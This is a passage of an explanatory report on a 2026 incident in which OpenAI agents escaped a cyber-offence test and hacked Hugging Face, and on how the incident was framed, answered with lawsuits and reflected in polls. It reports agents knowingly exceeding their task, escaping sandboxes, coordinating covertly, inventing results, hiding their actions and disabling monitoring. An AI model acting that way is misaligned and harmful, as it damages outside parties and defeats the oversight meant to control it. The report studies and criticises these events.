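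OpenAI has not disclosed several facts. It has named Modal, a cloud computing company, as one of the businesses whose customers the agents affected, but refers to another service only as "Organization 1". (The agents took over a Modal customer's application, and Modal maintains that its own platform was not compromised.) OpenAI has also mentioned "a few accounts" that its models reached during other tests, without saying which. Forlini noted that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents, the wording of which could have encouraged or discouraged risky behaviour. METR reports that OpenAI withheld some quantities and limited how much of the agents' raw reasoning METR could quote, citing the protection of intellectual property.

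### Similar cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google

At first, people treated the break-in as something new. Delangue called it "very weird and unprecedented" in early August, according to CBS News. By then, other companies had started to find cases of their own.

The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its records, and by early August it had reported three cases in which a Claude model broke into a real outside system during a hacking test. Its September 9 assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covered those three and a fourth of the same kind. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because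 the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

In those cases, Claude didn't have to escape from anything, and it had been given a reason to think that nobody real would be harmed. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, escaped from a closed environment, and many noted that they were attacking an outside company. Anthropic's cases are better evidence of careless testing and of poor judgment by the models than of a determination to get around controls.

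Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Meta, like Anthropic, had acknowledged that its models hacked real systems during testing before release. In September, the *Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. Its headline called this the first known breakout by Google's AI.

Milder misbehaviour by AI agents was already well documented. In May 2026, two months before the break-in, METR published a Frontier Risk Report on the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It described 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from sandboxes, inventing results or hiding what they had done. Few people outside the field seem to have noticed the report, although it was arguably better evidence of a general problem than any single break-in.

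By the end of September it was therefore hard to describe the Hugging Face attack as a one-off caused by one company's negligence, though its size still sets it apart. OpenAI wrote on July 28 that it had found nothing else of comparable severity or scale in its records, and none of the other companies' disclosures described hundreds of agents cooperating. The run of announcements doesn't show that such events suddenly became more common in the summer of 2026. Anthropic, at least, found its incidents because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to look for them.

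### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's own response is the easiest consequence to trace, because the company cited the break-in as a reason in its documents. It stopped the ExploitGym tests on July 20. By July 25 it had halted all training and use of the research model that led the attack and of models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In remarks to the journalist Alex Heath, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Altman said that training of the next major model, Astra, had stopped for two weeks. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26. OpenAI has since released Astra.

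OpenAI had other reasons for these measures besides the break-in. It wrote that it was separately responding to Astra's capabilities, and Altman said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". A company that expected its next model to be much better at hacking might have tightened security that summer anyway. The break-in probably made the changes faster and larger, but OpenAI's documents don't show by how much.

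OpenAI's most specific change was to its monitoring. Before the attack, it had automated systems that read the reasoning its models write as they work, but it wasn't running them on these tests. In August it required them for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The most serious alerts now go to staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

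OpenAI claims that this monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had improved the system using what it learned from the incident, so the result doesn't show how well the system would catch a different one. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not look like this one.

Later evidence supports the caution. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test of the monitoring OpenAI had in place on July 21, and described several ways an agent could have avoided it. That same month, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI has continued to expand its monitoring, which now covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

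### How industry and government responded

The break-in also gave new arguments to people who wanted fewer restrictions on AI. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* traces the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group led by the chipmaker Nvidia, to frustration that Hugging Face couldn't use American companies' best models to investigate the attack and had to use a Chinese one. Platformer regards the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort to present open models, which anyone can download, as safety tools while governments consider limiting them. The alliance took the attack as evidence that defenders need freer access to powerful models, which is close to the opposite of Hobbhahn's conclusion that nobody knows how to make powerful agents fully safe.

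Other people wanted AI development to slow down, and Constantin described the attack as a trigger for such appeals in Washington, Berlin and London. The wider debate also included *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company employees, and a bill in Congress on emergency shutdowns of AI systems. Timing alone is poor evidence that the break-in led to either of them. People had been calling for a pause since at least the open letter of March 2023, and proposals like these often exist before an event draws attention to them.

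The break-in's link to an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is plausible but looser. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry that began in the summer. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, which are relevant to the break-in, but also about privacy policies, which have little to do with it. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The inquiry therefore extends well beyond one attack by one company's agents, and it has produced no public finding against either company.

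On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta argues that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He says the resulting danger to infrastructure, institutions and the public makes the company a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

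This legal theory suits a low-harm incident because much of it rests on what OpenAI's conduct could lead to. It also brings the argument about signal value before a court, which may have to decide how much danger an attack reveals when it injures nobody.

According to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), Bonta's complaint also alleges that OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company then refused to give details of all of these events. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Bonta's phrase "80 known incidents". Nobody outside OpenAI can yet judge how alarming that number is, because it could include dozens of serious escapes or mostly minor cases like the notes that agents left for one another in May.

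OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, so the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google have become part of its defence. The company also pointed to the detailed reports it had published, but Bonta is using some of OpenAI's disclosures against it, including the October admission about disabled monitoring. METR had worried that its own investigation might discourage companies from being open about such incidents, and a lawsuit seeking their profits could discourage them much more. But if OpenAI did withhold details, as the suit alleges, voluntary disclosure was already falling short. The case was still at an early stage in the first week of December.

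## How does the way an incident is described change what people conclude?

People who accept nearly all the same facts about the Hugging Face break-in disagree about what kind of event it was. California's attorney general treats it as the result of a company's missing safeguards. Some members of Congress treat it as a reason to make sure that AI systems can be switched off. Each of these descriptions is a frame, meaning that it selects a cause, a party to blame and a remedy. It is much harder to show that a frame changed what anyone else believed than to show that people framed the break-in differently.

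### Changing the words and changing the emphasis

The classic demonstration of framing is an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease likely to kill 600 people and choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read that the first programme would certainly save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. In that group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. When the first programme was described as one in which 400 people would certainly die, only 22% chose it. Researchers call this equivalence framing because the two descriptions are logically the same.

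News about AI incidents mostly involves emphasis framing, in which a speaker stresses some true facts and leaves out others. One reporter might write that OpenAI's agents found an unknown software flaw and got out of an isolated test. Another might write that OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking and wasn't monitoring the agents' reasoning. Both reports would be accurate, but their readers could reasonably reach different conclusions because they would have learned different facts.

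"The agents went rogue" and "the agents exceeded their instructions" may describe the same actions, but "rogue" also suggests a motive, or a machine that nobody can stop. Much of the argument about the break-in has been over whether those suggestions are true.

### Five descriptions of one break-in

| Description | Whom it blames | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|
| A machine gone rogue | The model, and a field that can't reliably control such models | Shutdown powers, a slowdown or a ban |
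| An ordinary security failure | Whoever built the test environment | Better isolation and monitoring |
| A negligent company | OpenAI's managers | Liability, audits and compulsory incident reports |
| A marketing stunt | OpenAI's publicists and the journalists who repeated them | More sceptical reporting |
| A society of agents | The agents as a group | Limits on how agents communicate |

Much of the early coverage described a machine out of control. In July the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), a magazine about man-made threats to humanity, reported that two models "had gone rogue and hacked into Hugging Face". The computer scientist Cal Newport collected other examples, including the *Wall Street Journal*'s "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares" and the Associated Press's "James Cameron did warn us", a reference to *The Terminator*. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth,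 2026) reported that observers considered the incident the first real case of a loss-of-control scenario, though its immediate consequences were limited.

If people see the machine as the problem, the obvious remedy is a way to stop it. Within two days of OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) explains that the bill would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and to be able to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. "Powerful AI systems can go rogue," Lieu said. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against extinction risk from AI, went further, renewing calls for an international ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

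People who use the word "rogue" don't all mean the same thing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) applied it to agents that had reached another company's network without any human's knowledge or approval, but noted that they never copied themselves off OpenAI's computers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argued that playing down the event as anything other than "a misaligned AI going rogue" missed the point. (A misaligned AI is one that doesn't behave as its makers intend.) The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, called the incident the clearest warning shot so far that AI is approaching a level where it may become catastrophically dangerous.

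Critics of the word "rogue" usually object to its stronger meaning, that the machine has a malicious plan of its own. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, said that the models had not decided to attack "while twirling their digital moustache". He compared them to a dog that is told to fetch a ball and heads through an open garden gate for one in the park down the road.

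Both sides can be right, because the agents did things nobody had authorised and there is no evidence that they wanted to hurt anyone. But METR's later findings make Buckley's comparison less convincing. A dog doesn't know that the park is out of bounds, whereas the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and most went ahead anyway.

Security specialists tended to see the incident as a familiar kind of mistake. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", and Jake Williams of IANS Research said that a story about a model escaping its sandbox is also an admission that someone built the sandbox wrong. One researcher told Scientific American that the test was "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored", and another suggested that OpenAI should have cut the test off from the outside world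 completely. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* compared the AI to a bear.

This description doesn't rule out a serious danger from AI, though it sounds reassuring because engineers can fix a badly built test. Katerina Mitrokotsa, another cybersecurity professor who spoke to Live Science, warned that containment gets harder to guarantee as models get better at the kind of hacking OpenAI was testing.

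People who call OpenAI negligent start from the same errors but ask who allowed them. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, count about nine weeks between OpenAI's first warning signs and the end of its experiments. By early November, when they wrote, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states were investigating the break-in. They fear that investigators who begin by asking why a model behaved strangely will make the attack look unforeseeable and so help OpenAI defend itself. They want investigators to begin with the managers' decisions. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, similarly argues that treating the agents' autonomy as the cause hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible.

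The negligence account gained support on September 29, when the *New York Times* reported that two employees had warned top executives months before the attack. They worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted the report in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) and concluded that OpenAI should replace its management.

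Klonick wants Congress to require incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their models, liability for harm to third parties, and security standards for internal tests. None of these proposals depends on believing that models are about to go rogue. She is less enthusiastic about a kill switch, which she sees as a remedy for a machine that is too powerful rather than for a company that cut corners, but a careless company may need one too. OpenAI confirmed on July 20 that its models were involved, and Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues report that it found a last copy of the research model still running on July 29. A legal duty to be able to stop a system quickly would have been useful whether the model was too powerful or the company cut corners.

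### The marketing charge

Some people suspected that OpenAI was advertising. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* quoted Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher and hacker, who called the July 21 statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Hutchins said that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers would have written his press release. Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, found the story "a little too clean" because it let OpenAI show off a frightening ability while appearing responsible, and it made Hugging Face look good too. The media researcher Johannes Klingebiel thought the talk of a rogue model let OpenAI avoid admitting that it had botched an experiment. He said this works because journalists on a deadline repeat what companies give them.

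A stronger version of the charge, popular on the social network Bluesky, was that the attack itself was a stunt. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, called this "ridiculous". He replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models, which had hacked one of its partners, that the company hadn't noticed for days, and that law enforcement had got involved. He took more seriously the idea that OpenAI might gain from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' abilities, but he doubted that the gain could outweigh the risk of a model that nobody can control. Newton also disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.

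Later evidence has made the strong version of the claim, that OpenAI staged the attack, even less plausible. METR and Redwood examined the agents' records and found a real attack, and OpenAI now faces a lawsuit that seeks some of its profits. Newton reported that safety experts thought the attack met the definition of a "critical" cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's own safety framework. The framework commits the company to halting further development of a model with such abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company staging a stunt would have had good reason to avoid one that raised the question of whether it had to halt development.

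Klonick makes a more modest claim, which these objections do not refute. She argues that OpenAI's "apology doubles as an advertisement", though she says plainly that the company did not arrange the breach for publicity. OpenAI described models so capable and persistent that they broke out of containment, and then brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives defenders access to the same models. Klonick calls this "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts a company's grandest claims about its product and so helps to promote it, which even a sincere warning can do.

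The complaint that OpenAI blamed the machine fits its first statement better than its later one. In the first, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI said the AI had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", which makes the system sound both formidable and harmless. Its August 26 account no longer blamed only its models. It has a section called "An ecosystem of misalignment", but also sections on impossible tasks that gave the agents no safe way out and on gaps in OpenAI's own safeguards.

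### A society of agents

After OpenAI disclosed the message board in August, some commentators began describing a rogue community instead of a single rogue machine. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) wrote of "covert cooperation". The journalist Eoin Higgins collected more dramatic examples in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network saw "a whole emergent AI society" in the agents' messages, and Lieu wrote that they had "selected a leader, had kamikaze agents, and executed an attack". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel referred to three successive secret civilisations.

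This description has some merit, because the agents joined the attack partly to help one another, and someone who looked only at individual agents would miss that. It also suggests controlling and monitoring the channels through which agents can reach one another as a remedy.

But the word "society" suggests a diversity that copies of two models don't have. In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio reports that about 95% of the agents came from the research model alone. In his view, a thousand agents can provide many chances to catch a mistake, but they can also all repeat it. He calls such a group a "stochastic flock", after "stochastic parrot", a critical name for a language model that repeats patterns from its training text.

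The copying is a reason for doubt about leaders and civilisations, but it isn't much comfort about safety, because a flaw shared by a thousand copies can do more damage than a flaw in one.

### The case that human decisions were the cause

Higgins and Salvaggio both think that talk of rogue machines and societies hides the people responsible. Higgins blames commentators for accepting the AI industry's claims about how powerful its agents are, and says he can hardly imagine journalists trusting companies in another industry so readily. He also rightly notes that METR did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so its report can't show whether a competently built test would have contained the agents.

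The agents used stolen login details and previously unknown flaws to run commands on another company's machines. That is hacking in the ordinary sense, so Higgins goes too far when he says they were not really "hacking" but following a logical path to an outside server. He also writes that the agents coordinated "as they were instructed to do", but OpenAI meant to keep them apart in this test, although it had trained the research model to work with other agents.

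Salvaggio bases his case on three decisions by OpenAI. The company turned off the models' safety mechanisms, gave the agents impossible tasks with no way to quit, and left them a route to the internet. "Nobody sat at a computer and said 'go hack Hugging Face,'" he writes, but people who train a model to find exploits should expect it to find them. He overstates the first point, because some agents still refused to take part on ethical grounds. He supports the second well, quoting an agent that called attacking outside infrastructure "outside intended scope", then reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, and carried on.

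That message is good evidence that an impossible task pushed the agents towards the attack. It is equally good evidence that the agents went "rogue" as some people use the word, meaning only that they knowingly exceeded their instructions.

Others have also argued against saying that the models went rogue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had reported in July that they did, but on September 11 it published an analysis that attributed the breach to human decisions, as Higgins notes. In Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, Anirudh Dinesh described a chain of poor human choices and asked people to talk about AI as engineering rather than mythology. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called the rogue-machine account a distraction in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Bode's *AI Doomsday Bullshit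 Is Getting Tired* criticised the press for ignoring academics who had warned against such language.

Newton's other two replies answer arguments of this kind. One sceptic told him that agents have no agency, so the only intent is in the human prompt. Newton accepts that attributing values and intentions to a model can let its builders off too lightly, but he thinks AI companies are responsible for what their models do even though they don't fully control them. When someone told him the agents had merely done what they were programmed to do, he answered that OpenAI had trained them to achieve objectives, and that such models go to increasing lengths to do so.

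Another sceptic argued that the agents were only reproducing hacker stories and science fiction from their training data. Newton considers this irrelevant, because people should be more worried if fiction about dangerous AI helps to produce dangerous AI. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for its blackmail results, and still had to change how it trained its models.

Newton is persuasive about responsibility and control, but less fair when he accuses sceptics of being obsessed with definitions, because wording may matter a lot to an investigator or a jury. The human-decisions account only changes what people should worry about, though its supporters often treat it as a reason to worry less about catastrophe. If companies under commercial pressure keep making such decisions about more capable models, the danger could be just as large even if no machine has a will of its own.

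### The Engagious dial tests

Shortly after the break-in, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk using dial tests, in which people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

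In the first round, on July 28 and 29, the script told participants to worry about catastrophic risks because the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on August 13 and 20, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of the break-in before their session, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible scaremongering, and Engagious concluded that they had needed a real example.

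That is the closest thing to direct evidence that a low-harm incident can make catastrophe seem more likely, but it's weak evidence. Engagious gives no scores and doesn't say how many people took part, and focus groups are usually small. Everyone in July heard one script and everyone in August heard another, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The firm also made other changes between rounds. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also added an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Participants in the second round brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*, and Engagious suspects this acknowledgement was part of the reason. The acknowledgement may also have made the rest of the script easier to believe.

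The sponsor's interest is another reason for caution. Engagious doesn't name a client, but it set out to find a persuasive case for regulation and called its main script "pro-safety." Whoever paid for the work presumably wanted a message that would succeed, so Engagious would have had less reason than an academic to look for other explanations when a new script did well.

In the second script, according to Engagious's summary, participants heard that an OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, hacked others and engaged in deception. Nobody tested a version saying that OpenAI's staff had switched off filters and ignored warnings. So even if hearing about the break-in persuaded people, it is unclear whether they were responding to the event or to the portrayal of the model as deceptive.

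In the first round, participants supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk, so a more plausible catastrophe may not have changed their policy views much either.

### When catastrophe competes with jobs and children

A larger study from before the break-in seems to point the other way. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on October 20 and 21, 2025. They tested which of 18 short messages about AI would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

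Participants answered 15 questions each. For every question, they saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most compelling and the least compelling. On average, a participant saw each message a little more than three times, alongside different ones. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, so they can't rate them all highly.

Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk had the lowest average of the six themes. It ranked worst or second worst in most demographic groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although according to the study's abstract it was the worst theme in every group.

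Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, they have trouble grasping exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three are plausible, but the message test can't distinguish between them. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One odd message, about an AI therapist that left someone doubting what was real, lowered the average for mental health, and an awkward sentence about extinction could have lowered that theme's average too.

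A more basic limit is that the method measures only relative appeal, so one theme would have come last even if every message had been highly persuasive. The study shows that warnings of extinction were less motivating than warnings about jobs, not that they had no effect. Trippenbach and colleagues also have a practical interest in the answer, because they work for organisations that want to mobilise the public. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children as a way to get catastrophic risks regulated.

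Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi measured the effect of such warnings more directly in three preregistered experiments, published in *PNAS* in 2025. Preregistration means recording the plan for a study before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. They tested a common complaint from critics of the AI safety movement, that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing, such as reinforcing bias. Across the experiments, 10,800 people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits.

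The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risk but not less concerned about immediate harms, so the experiments found no sign of the distraction that critics fear. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read. Worrying more about one risk doesn't seem to make people worry less about another, at least over the length of an online survey. But Hoes and Gilardi studied individual attitudes. Journalists' space and politicians' time are more obviously limited, so talk of extinction could still crowd out other subjects in news coverage and politics.

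These results are more compatible than they first appear. A warning can make people more concerned about catastrophe even if jobs remain the issue more likely to get them to sign a petition. Similarly, the break-in could have made catastrophe seem more plausible to the people in Engagious's groups without making it a priority for them.

### Humanlike descriptions and blame

Critics of the word "rogue" make the testable prediction that people who hear that a machine acted on its own will blame the machine more and its makers less. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their "agent". It says that controlled research is still needed to establish how much humanlike wording matters and how long any effect lasts.

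*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports the most relevant experiments. Participants in Britain and the United States read a short story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. In the second study, 52 to 56 people read each of three versions of the story and rated how much they blamed the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100.

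| What happened in the story | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI decided to seek power, and chose hacking to get money | 49.4 | 73.2 |

In this experiment, blame shifted sharply from the user to the AI when the AI chose the method. Whether the AI also had a goal of its own made almost no difference. Correcting a "rogue" AI story by explaining that the models were only pursuing a goal humans had given them may therefore not reduce how much people blame the AI.

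Carro and Lagnado also found that when they added the AI's developer to the story, participants judged the developer to be an important cause of the harm. This reduced the responsibility they assigned to the user, but not to the AI. If this carries over to real events, journalists might correct the story better by explaining what OpenAI decided. Readers could then hold the company responsible and still believe that the AI played a part, which is close to Newton's view that both can be true.

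These experiments changed the events in the story as well as the words, so they don't show how describing the same event differently changes what people conclude. The stories also involved an ordinary user, whereas OpenAI both built the models and ran the test. The evidence is mixed on whether blaming a machine excuses people. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo, which found that people who see a mind in an AI system blame the system more and hold the human less accountable.

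An experiment by Epstein and colleagues (2020) came closer to testing words alone, but it was about credit rather than harm. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) reports that people in the experiment gave an AI system more responsibility for creating a painting when they read about it as a humanlike agent rather than a tool. Wording probably has a similar effect on blame for a hacking attack, but a painting harms nobody, and people may think more carefully when there is a victim.

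What happens to the blame people put on a machine also matters, because a court can't make an AI system pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors. Each considered two accidents to which generative AI had contributed, from a set that included a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, and 36% of them assigned some to the AI.

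The researchers then told the jurors that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. In between 27% and 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how one counts, they moved some of its share to the victim or the user instead of giving it all to the company. The researchers didn't vary how they described the AI, so the study didn't test framing. But it makes the fear of Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues more concrete. If talk of rogue agents leads a jury to blame the machine, the company that deployed it may not receive all of that blame.

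### Testing an incident against a warning

An abstract warning and a concrete incident probably affect people differently. Someone who hears that AI could end humanity has to decide whether to trust the speaker. When the speaker runs an AI company, a listener may suspect self-interest, and the conservatives in Engagious's first round were unmoved by such speakers. An account of an incident depends less on anyone's authority. It also gives people something to picture, and they can ask what a stronger AI system might do instead of whether one could ever escape a test.

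People can use the details of an incident to dismiss it. They can decide that one company made a mistake, or that the danger was small because nothing terrible happened, as people did with near misses in experiments by Tinsley and Dillon. General warnings are harder to dismiss this way because they don't depend on the facts of any one case. So an incident might persuade more people than a warning if the speaker presents it as a narrow escape, but fewer if the speaker presents it as a fixable mistake.

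A randomised experiment could test this. Researchers would assign people at random to read one of several texts of the same length:

- an unrelated article;
- a general warning from AI executives;
- an account of the break-in that emphasises what the agents did;
- an account that emphasises what OpenAI's staff decided;
- an account of an equally damaging break-in by human hackers.

The text about human hackers matters because reading about any alarming event may make people more worried about everything. If that text raised fear of AI catastrophe as much as the one about the agents did, the content of the AI incident would not explain the increase. To study wording alone, the researchers could add two more accounts that are identical except that one calls the agents "rogue" and the other says they exceeded their instructions.

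Everyone would then answer the same questions about how likely an AI catastrophe is, who was to blame for the break-in, which remedies they support, and where AI ranks among the country's problems. The researchers would also need to ask whether people had already heard of the break-in, and question them again some weeks later to see which effects had lasted.

Such a study would need about 11,000 participants across the seven texts, close to the number in Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments combined. When about half of people hold the view in question, researchers need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of five percentage points between two groups. Comparing conservatives with liberals, as Engagious did, would require considerably more participants.

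## Did opinion polls move after the 2026 incidents?

The polls don't show a clear jump in fear of AI after July 2026, but most of them could not have detected a small one. For a fair test, one pollster would have to ask the same question, in the same words, of similar samples shortly before the Hugging Face break-in and again once people had heard of it. The news came out in stages, beginning with Hugging Face's announcement on July 16 and OpenAI's admission on July 21, and other companies' disclosures continued into September. A poll from late July could therefore capture only first reactions, while one from late September would reflect two months of such stories and whatever else people had read about AI.

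### The trouble with comparing pollsters

Whether concern appears to have risen or fallen after the summer's rogue-agent incidents depends on which earlier poll is used for comparison. In October, 64% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, according to a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC), reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). That was lower than the 71% found in May by The Economist/YouGov (2026), a regular poll, but higher than the 59% in a January Fox News poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

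Poll results depend heavily on the answers offered. The May poll let people choose only "too fast", "the right pace" or "too slowly". Pew's February poll, reported in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026), also accepted "not sure", which 16% chose, while 63% chose "too quickly".

The same problem can arise within a single firm's polls. When YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI on July 25–27, days after OpenAI's admission, 63% said it was advancing too quickly, down from 71% in May. But the three answers YouGov reported add up to only 89%. The other 11% were presumably unsure, which was not an option in May. Among people who gave one of the three answers, 71% said too quickly in both polls. This correction is rough, since the unsure might have answered differently from everyone else if they had to choose, but it removes the whole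 drop.

Questions about worry are also hard to compare. In early April, YouGov (2026) asked people to select any feelings they had about advances in AI from a list, and 47% selected "concerned". In Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), dated July 13, 61% agreed that they felt anxious about the rise of AI. Agreeing with a statement is easier than picking a word from a list, so these results aren't evidence of a 14-point rise in three months.

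### Questions that pollsters repeated

Two comparisons come close to the fair test, and neither shows a rise in negative views of AI. In late July, YouGov found that 73% of Americans did not trust AI to make ethical decisions, down from 75% about eight weeks earlier. The share who did trust it rose from 7% to 11%. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 55% in March. The share who expected more good than harm was 34% both times.

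But these polls are weak tests of fear of catastrophe. Three quarters of Americans already distrusted AI's ethics before the break-in, so distrust had limited room to rise, and many people probably hadn't heard the news by July 25. Quinnipiac's poll allowed more time for an effect to appear, but its question was about daily life. Someone could be horrified by the break-in and still expect AI to be useful at work.

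Opinion had soured more before the break-in. Quinnipiac University (2026) had asked the same question in April 2025, when 44% expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life. That share had risen 11 points by March 2026 and did not rise over the following six months, which included the break-in. Some of the earlier rise came from people forming an opinion, since the share without one fell from 18% to 11%.

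Pew's last survey before the news broke ended on June 28. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) report that concern among adults under 30 had risen from 47% to 55% in a year, becoming a majority view in that group for the first time. Concern among people aged 50 to 64 had fallen from 52% to 47%. If Pew's next survey finds young adults even more worried, the increase could be the same trend continuing rather than an effect of the incidents.

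The Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that ended on July 19 is a better baseline, because most of its respondents had also taken part in the spring. Annenberg interviewed half of the sample in June and the other half from July 7, so only the last four days of interviews came after Hugging Face's announcement, and none came after OpenAI's admission. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States was 39%, compared with 42% in the spring, a difference small enough to be due to chance. At least on this question, then, there was no upward trend just before the break-in that could be mistaken for its effect. Annenberg has published no results from after July for comparison.

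A survey for Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* ran from July 5 to August 1, so it began before news of the break-in and ended after it. It found that 30% of Americans described themselves as angry about AI, up from 19% in late 2024. The two surveys are much too far apart to attribute the rise to the break-in, but the researchers could compare answers given before and after the news. If interviews ran at an even pace, about 2,000 people answered before July 16 and about 2,200 after July 20. Comparing these groups would be one of the best available tests of whether the news changed opinion, provided that early and late respondents were otherwise similar.

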